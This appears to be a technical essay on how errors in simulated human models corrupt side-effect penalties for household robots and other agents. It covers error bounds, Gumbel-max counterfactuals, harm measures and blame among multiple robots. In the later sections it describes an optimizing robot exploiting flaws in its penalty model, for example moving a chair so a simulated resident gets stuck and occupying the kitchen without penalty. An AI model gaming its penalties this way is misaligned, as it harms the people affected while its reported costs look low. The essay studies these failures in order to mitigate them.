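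Some errors instead matter less as the conversation continues. A customer who gives the order number too early skips a few of the agent's questions, but the database often ends up the same. In τ-bench, the simulated customer has a written goal, which helps bring the conversation back toward the right result, as the blueprint did for the Minecraft builders. Forecasts of what real customers would have done usually lack such a goal, and some of those customers would have stopped replying.

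## How a prediction error becomes a penalty error

If a simulated customer stays in a conversation longer than the real one would have, or a simulated builder works more slowly, any penalty calculated from that simulation will be wrong too. How wrong depends on what is at stake, how many steps the forecast covers and what the AI agent does with the result. An example with a single houseplant is enough to show this.

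The plant is worth 10 points. One evening a robot occupies the kitchen, so the resident can't reach the sink and the plant dies. If the robot had been idle, the resident would have watered the plant with probability 0.7, and the water would have saved it. The right expected penalty is therefore 0.7 · 10, or 7 points.

A model that assumes perfect planning, as self-play does in Overcooked, predicts that the resident waters the plant every time. A clone that tends to get stuck on the way to the sink predicts it only 20% of the time. Suppose staying out of the kitchen costs the robot 5 points of its own task:

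| Human model | Chance of watering | Penalty for going in | Robot's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct forecast | 0.7 | 7 | stays out |
| Perfect planner | 1.0 | 10 | stays out |
| Stuck clone | 0.2 | 2 | goes in |

With the stuck clone, the robot goes in, which saves 5 points but causes an expected loss of 7. The perfect planner's error does no harm here, but it would if staying out lost 8 points, because then the robot should go in. In general, the clone's error reverses the decision when staying out loses between 2 and 7 points, and the planner's error does so when staying out loses between 7 and 10.

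Cross-entropy ranks these two models in the opposite order. The planner assigns zero probability to the evenings when the resident forgets, so its cross-entropy is infinite, while the clone's is 1.19. A designer who chose by cross-entropy would pick the clone, and the plant would die.

### Adding up small errors

The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. The distance between the resident and the stuck clone is (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) / 2 = 0.5, and the penalty is off by 0.5 · 10 = 5 points. For a single choice, the error can't exceed the maximum penalty times this distance.

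A similar limit holds for a whole evening of T steps. Let e be the average distance per step between the model's probabilities and the real resident's, over the states the real resident would reach with the robot idle. Then:

1. Start the real and the simulated resident in the same state, and let them make the same choice as often as their probabilities allow. In any state, they then differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance there.
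2. Until they differ, they stay in the same state. So the chance that they first differ at step t is at most the average distance at that step.
3. Adding these chances over all the steps, the chance that they ever differ is at most T · e.
4. If they never differ, the penalty is right. If they do, it is off by at most its maximum, D_max.

So

|estimated penalty − true expected penalty| ≤ D_max · T · e

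With e = 0.02 and 20 steps, the plant penalty is off by at most 10 · 20 · 0.02 = 4 points, which still rules something out. With 400 steps, the length of an Overcooked test game, the limit is 80 points, which is useless for a penalty that can't exceed 10. At this e, the bound is empty from 50 steps on. (If the penalty applies at every step instead of once, D_max also grows with T, so the limit grows with the square of the number of steps.)

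The true error can be far below the bound, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose the clone sets out to water the plant on 70% of evenings, as the resident does, but has a 2% chance at each step of freezing for the rest of the evening:

| Steps to the plant | Error the bound allows | Clone's chance of watering | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 points | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 62 | any | 0.20 | 2.0 |
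| 400 | any | 0.0002 | 0.0 |

At 62 steps, this is the stuck clone from the first table. Even at 20 steps, its penalty is low enough that the robot goes in.

This clone would score well on a next-action test, because it is never wrong by more than 0.02 anywhere on the real resident's path. Another model might have the same e because it sometimes walks around the table the wrong way, yet water the plant exactly as often as the resident. Only rollouts can distinguish these two models, and they have to run for as many steps as the penalty will use.

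### What people usually do and what this person would have done

The 7-point penalty is based on what the resident usually does. Suppose the robot's camera shows the resident coming to the door with a watering can, seeing the robot and turning back. The resident would almost certainly have watered the plant, so the penalty for this evening should be close to 10. If the resident was away all night, the penalty should be zero.

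If the first kind of evening happens 70% of the time and the second 30%, the average is still 7. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proves in general that forecasts of what would have happened in each observed episode average out to the ordinary forecast. A robot that decides in advance whether to go in can therefore use the average of 7. The observations matter when somebody later asks what the robot did to this plant, and for any penalty that counts losses but not gains.

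Gerstenberg (2024) explains in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that the law uses both kinds of comparison. The *but-for test* compares what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's action, and the *reasonable person test* compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver is of the second kind.

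People seem to judge responsibility by thinking about the particular case. In one of Gerstenberg's animations, a figure moves a block out of another's way. Participants held the helper much less responsible for the other's success if a second route had been open all along, even though the figures moved the same way in both versions. Intentions also mattered. Participants held a figure partly responsible if it tried to get in the way, even when the other would have failed anyway.

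### The Gumbel-max model

On another evening the robot works in a corner and leaves the sink free. Its noise deters some people, so the resident waters the plant with probability 0.6 when the robot is working and 0.7 when it is idle. The robot sees the resident water the plant. Running the human model again gives a probability of 0.7 that the resident would also have watered it with the robot idle, but that ignores what the robot has just seen.

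Oberst and Sontag's *Gumbel-max* model uses the observation. It gives each option a score,

score = ln p + g

where p is the option's probability and g is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, the bell-like curve in McFadden's theory of travel choice. The option with the highest score wins, and each option wins with exactly its probability p. The g's stand for everything about this evening that the human model leaves out, such as the resident's mood. To compute the baseline, one keeps the g's that fit the observed choice and changes only the p's.

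In the baseline, the score for watering rises by 0.15, from ln 0.6 + g to ln 0.7 + g. The score for not watering falls by 0.29, because its probability drops from 0.4 to 0.3. Watering already had the higher score, and the gap has widened, so the resident would certainly have watered the plant.

If the resident was seen not watering while the robot worked, there is a 25% chance that they would have watered had it been idle. Overall, 70% would water with the robot idle. That includes all of the 60% who water with it working, so the other 10 percentage points must come from the remaining 40%. The penalty for a plant that dies on such an evening is therefore 2.5 points, whereas a fresh run of the human model would give a penalty of 7.

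Oberst and Sontag applied the model to changes in patients' health. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same equations to agents' choices of action, which the plant example requires.

Reusing the noise from an observed episode does help where researchers can check the answer. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) had a language model configure an emulated mobile network and asked what would have happened after a different instruction. They found the true answer by rerunning the emulator with the same random seed, which can't be done with a resident. Forecasts that used noise inferred from the episode had an average error of 0.15 for network throughput, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the emulator and 0.33 for a fresh run of a simpler simulator.

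### Why data can't settle the noise model

Gumbel-max is only one way to link the two evenings. Each row below describes a population that waters the plant 60% of the time when the robot works and 70% when it is idle:

| Noise model | Water either way | Only if robot is idle | Only if robot works | Never | Penalty per dead plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel-max | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 2.5 |
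| Fresh draw | 42% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 7 |
| Opposite extreme | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 10 |

A million coin tosses would measure the 60% and the 70% very precisely but still not distinguish the rows, because the robot can't be both working and idle on the same evening. Watching the same resident for months would help if they stayed in the same column every evening, but not if the column changed with their mood.

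Oberst and Sontag defend their choice with a principle they call *counterfactual stability*. If one option's probability rises by at least as large a factor as another's, a person who chose the first wouldn't have switched to the second. With two options, this principle alone gives the Gumbel-max answer. It rules out everybody in the fourth column, such as people who remember the plant because of the working robot, even though it sounds reasonable.

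With three or more options, stability no longer determines a single model. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves that the noise must be Gumbel if probabilities follow the exponential rule and each choice comes from fixed values plus independent noise, identically distributed for every option. Gumbel-max is therefore the natural model for a Boltzmann-rational resident of McFadden's kind. But this conclusion depends on the assumption about independent noise, which we can't confirm from the choices either.

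In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) instead compute the range of answers across all noise models that fit the same probabilities. Without further assumptions, their formulas give a range of 0.5 to 1 for the resident who was seen watering. They also criticize Gumbel-max, using an example in which three outcomes have chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the second one happens. In the alternative world, the second is impossible and the others have chances of 40% and 60%. Gumbel-max raises the 60% to 65%, although that outcome could have happened the first time and didn't. They add an assumption that forbids this, but data can't test that assumption either.

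The ranges shrink as events become more predictable. In one grid world, the average width was 0.65 when moves were very unreliable and 0.10 when they were mostly reliable. A better human model gives more accurate probabilities, and if those probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, the choice of noise model also matters less.

The probabilities are also estimates. If the 0.6 and the 0.7 could each be off by 0.05, the penalty for a dead plant could be anywhere from 0 to 4.4 points, even assuming Gumbel-max. A follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), derives ranges that cover both the error in the probabilities and the uncertainty about the causal model.

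### Penalizing only the harm

Whether the noise model matters depends on what the designer penalizes. The robot's work in the corner lowers the plant's chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.6, an average loss of 1 point in every row of the table. But a designer may want to count only the plants that die because of the robot, without subtracting those that live because of it. The third column of the table shows this penalty, which is 1, 2.8 or 4 points per evening depending on the noise model.

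Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue for counting harm separately. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills the rest. Under either, 80% survive. But the first never kills anyone who would have lived, while the second does so to 10% of patients. They define harm as

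h = E[ max(0, U_default − U_actual) ]

where U_actual is how well off the person is and U_default is how well off they would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. The agent then maximizes U − λ · h, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. In a model of doses of an antipsychotic drug, they found that a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while giving up only 2% of the benefit.

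This objective is attractive for a household robot, since most people would mind a plant the robot killed more than one that died because they forgot it. But the designer must choose a noise model or work with a range.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to judging harm only by comparing outcomes. They describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have destroyed it. The refugees would have died anyway, but the drone clearly harmed them. The robot could do something similar by throwing the plant in the bin. Its penalty would be 7 points instead of 10, because the resident might have let the plant die, and only 2 with the stuck clone.

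Their definition lets one hold some facts fixed, such as that the plant in the bin never dried out, when asking whether the robot caused the loss. It then compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, which people may dispute. It can also cover omissions, such as failing to water a neighbor's plants after promising to. An inaction baseline would not penalize a robot that broke this promise. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition labels some harmless actions harmful and is too hard to compute in all but simple models. They offer an extended version of their own measure for cases where the course of events matters.

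### Dividing the penalty among several robots

Suppose two robots stand in the hall. Each leaves a gap, but together they block the way to the kitchen, and the plant dies. If either had been idle, the resident would have had the usual 0.7 chance of watering it. Penalizing each robot for the difference it made gives 7 points each, a total of 14 for a loss of 7. If each robot had blocked the hall by itself, removing just one would have changed nothing, so neither would be penalized.

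*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways of dividing blame among agents, where blame is measured against the best policies they could have followed. One is the *Shapley value*, which averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could change their behavior. If the alternative is idleness, it assigns each robot 3.5 points in both cases. Its drawback is that an agent can receive more blame after switching to a policy that improves the result.

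They also propose that an agent shouldn't receive more blame just because the agents' policies are uncertain. They call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to punishing one innocent. This principle conflicts with caution when applied to the resident's policy. If the resident's chance of watering is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, the penalty for a single robot entering the kitchen should be at most 4 points, so the robot enters when doing so is worth 5. A designer who wants to protect the plant would set the penalty at 9. Blackstone consistency seems better for judging a robot afterwards, while the higher penalty seems better for training it.

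In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024), a central monitor divides a joint penalty R among robots in proportion to

bᵢ = ½ · (R* + R − Rᵢ)

where R* is the largest possible penalty and Rᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If a third robot is charging in the bedroom when the other two block the hall, and R = R* = 7, the two in the hall pay 2.8 points each and the third pays 1.4 for something it couldn't have prevented. The monitor also has to know R in advance, so this method divides the penalty but doesn't supply the forecast of the resident.

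### Why optimization finds the model's mistakes

The robot picks the plan with the highest reward after subtracting the estimated penalty. Plans whose penalties are underestimated score too high, so the robot picks them too often, even if it has no information about the human model's errors.

Suppose there are 100 ways to tidy the kitchen, and each gains the robot 5 points compared with staying out but harms the plant's owner by 7. The human model is right on average, but its penalty estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimated penalty is about 2. Because that is less than the 5 points it gains, the robot goes in. It did the same with the stuck clone, but this model is unbiased.

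Oberst and Sontag give an example from a simulation of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They learned a model from 1,000 simulated patient records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes status. Patients could go home only when all four vital signs, including glucose, were normal and treatment had stopped. Glucose problems were fairly rare, so the model learned that stopping treatment usually led to discharge when the other three signs were normal. The policy optimized on this model stopped treating patients whose glucose was dangerously low. Two standard methods rated it above the policy that had produced the records, but it did worse in the simulator.

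The Gumbel-max forecasts were just as optimistic, but they helped to find the fault by identifying the 10% of patients who had died and whom the model predicted the new policy would save. A doctor reading those patients' charts could have seen the low glucose.

A robot can also create the conditions in which the clone makes a mistake. Suppose the clone gets stuck whenever a chair is out of place, while a real resident walks around it. The robot moves the chair for a negligible penalty and then occupies the kitchen. A stepwise baseline starts with the chair already moved, so the simulated resident gets stuck and the plant dies in the baseline too. Occupying the kitchen therefore incurs no penalty. A baseline of inaction from the start prevents this, because the chair never moves. But the robot can still favor evenings when the clone would have got stuck anyway.

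### Ensembles, uncertainty ranges and fresh data

One remedy is an *ensemble*, several human models trained separately. Averaging the estimates of five models with independent errors would cut the standard deviation in the tidying example from 2 points to 0.9. The lowest estimated penalty among the 100 plans would then be 4.8, still just low enough to send the robot in. Using the highest of the five estimates is safer, but it would sometimes keep the robot out when it should go in.

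The models' errors are also rarely independent. The two Overcooked clones predicted each other much better than they predicted real people, and language models share many faults when they play customers. So agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that the models are right, though disagreement is a useful warning that recordings are scarce.

The robot could also plan for the top of an uncertainty range, as Lally and colleagues' planner does by preparing for the worst noise model in its range. In their less predictable grid world, its average worst-case score was −81, compared with −230 for a planner that assumed Gumbel-max. But it was cautious, and often kept to the observed course of action unless it could guarantee an improvement.

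Selection also makes ranges less reliable. If 80% of ranges contain the true penalty and the misses fall equally on both sides, about ten of the 100 tidying plans have a true penalty above the top of their range, and the robot is most likely to choose these plans. The forecasts of economic experiments described earlier had well-calibrated ranges, but those experiments had not been chosen for having low forecasts.

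Collecting fresh human data with coin tosses, as described earlier, deals with the problem most directly. Ten evenings with the robot idle are enough to detect the stuck clone. If the true chance that the resident waters the plant on a given evening is 0.7, the probability of at least five waterings is 95%, but if the true chance is 0.2, that probability is only 3%. Estimating the 0.7 to within 0.1 takes about 80 evenings. Each evening loses 5 points of work, so the first test loses 50 points and the second 400.

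These evenings should include the situations the robot's current plans would create, such as a kitchen with the chair out of place. Otherwise the designer corrects the human model for situations the robot no longer creates. Each correction also changes which plans appear to have the lowest penalty, so the robot switches to plans whose penalties are still wrong. The designer therefore has to keep collecting data for as long as the robot keeps learning.
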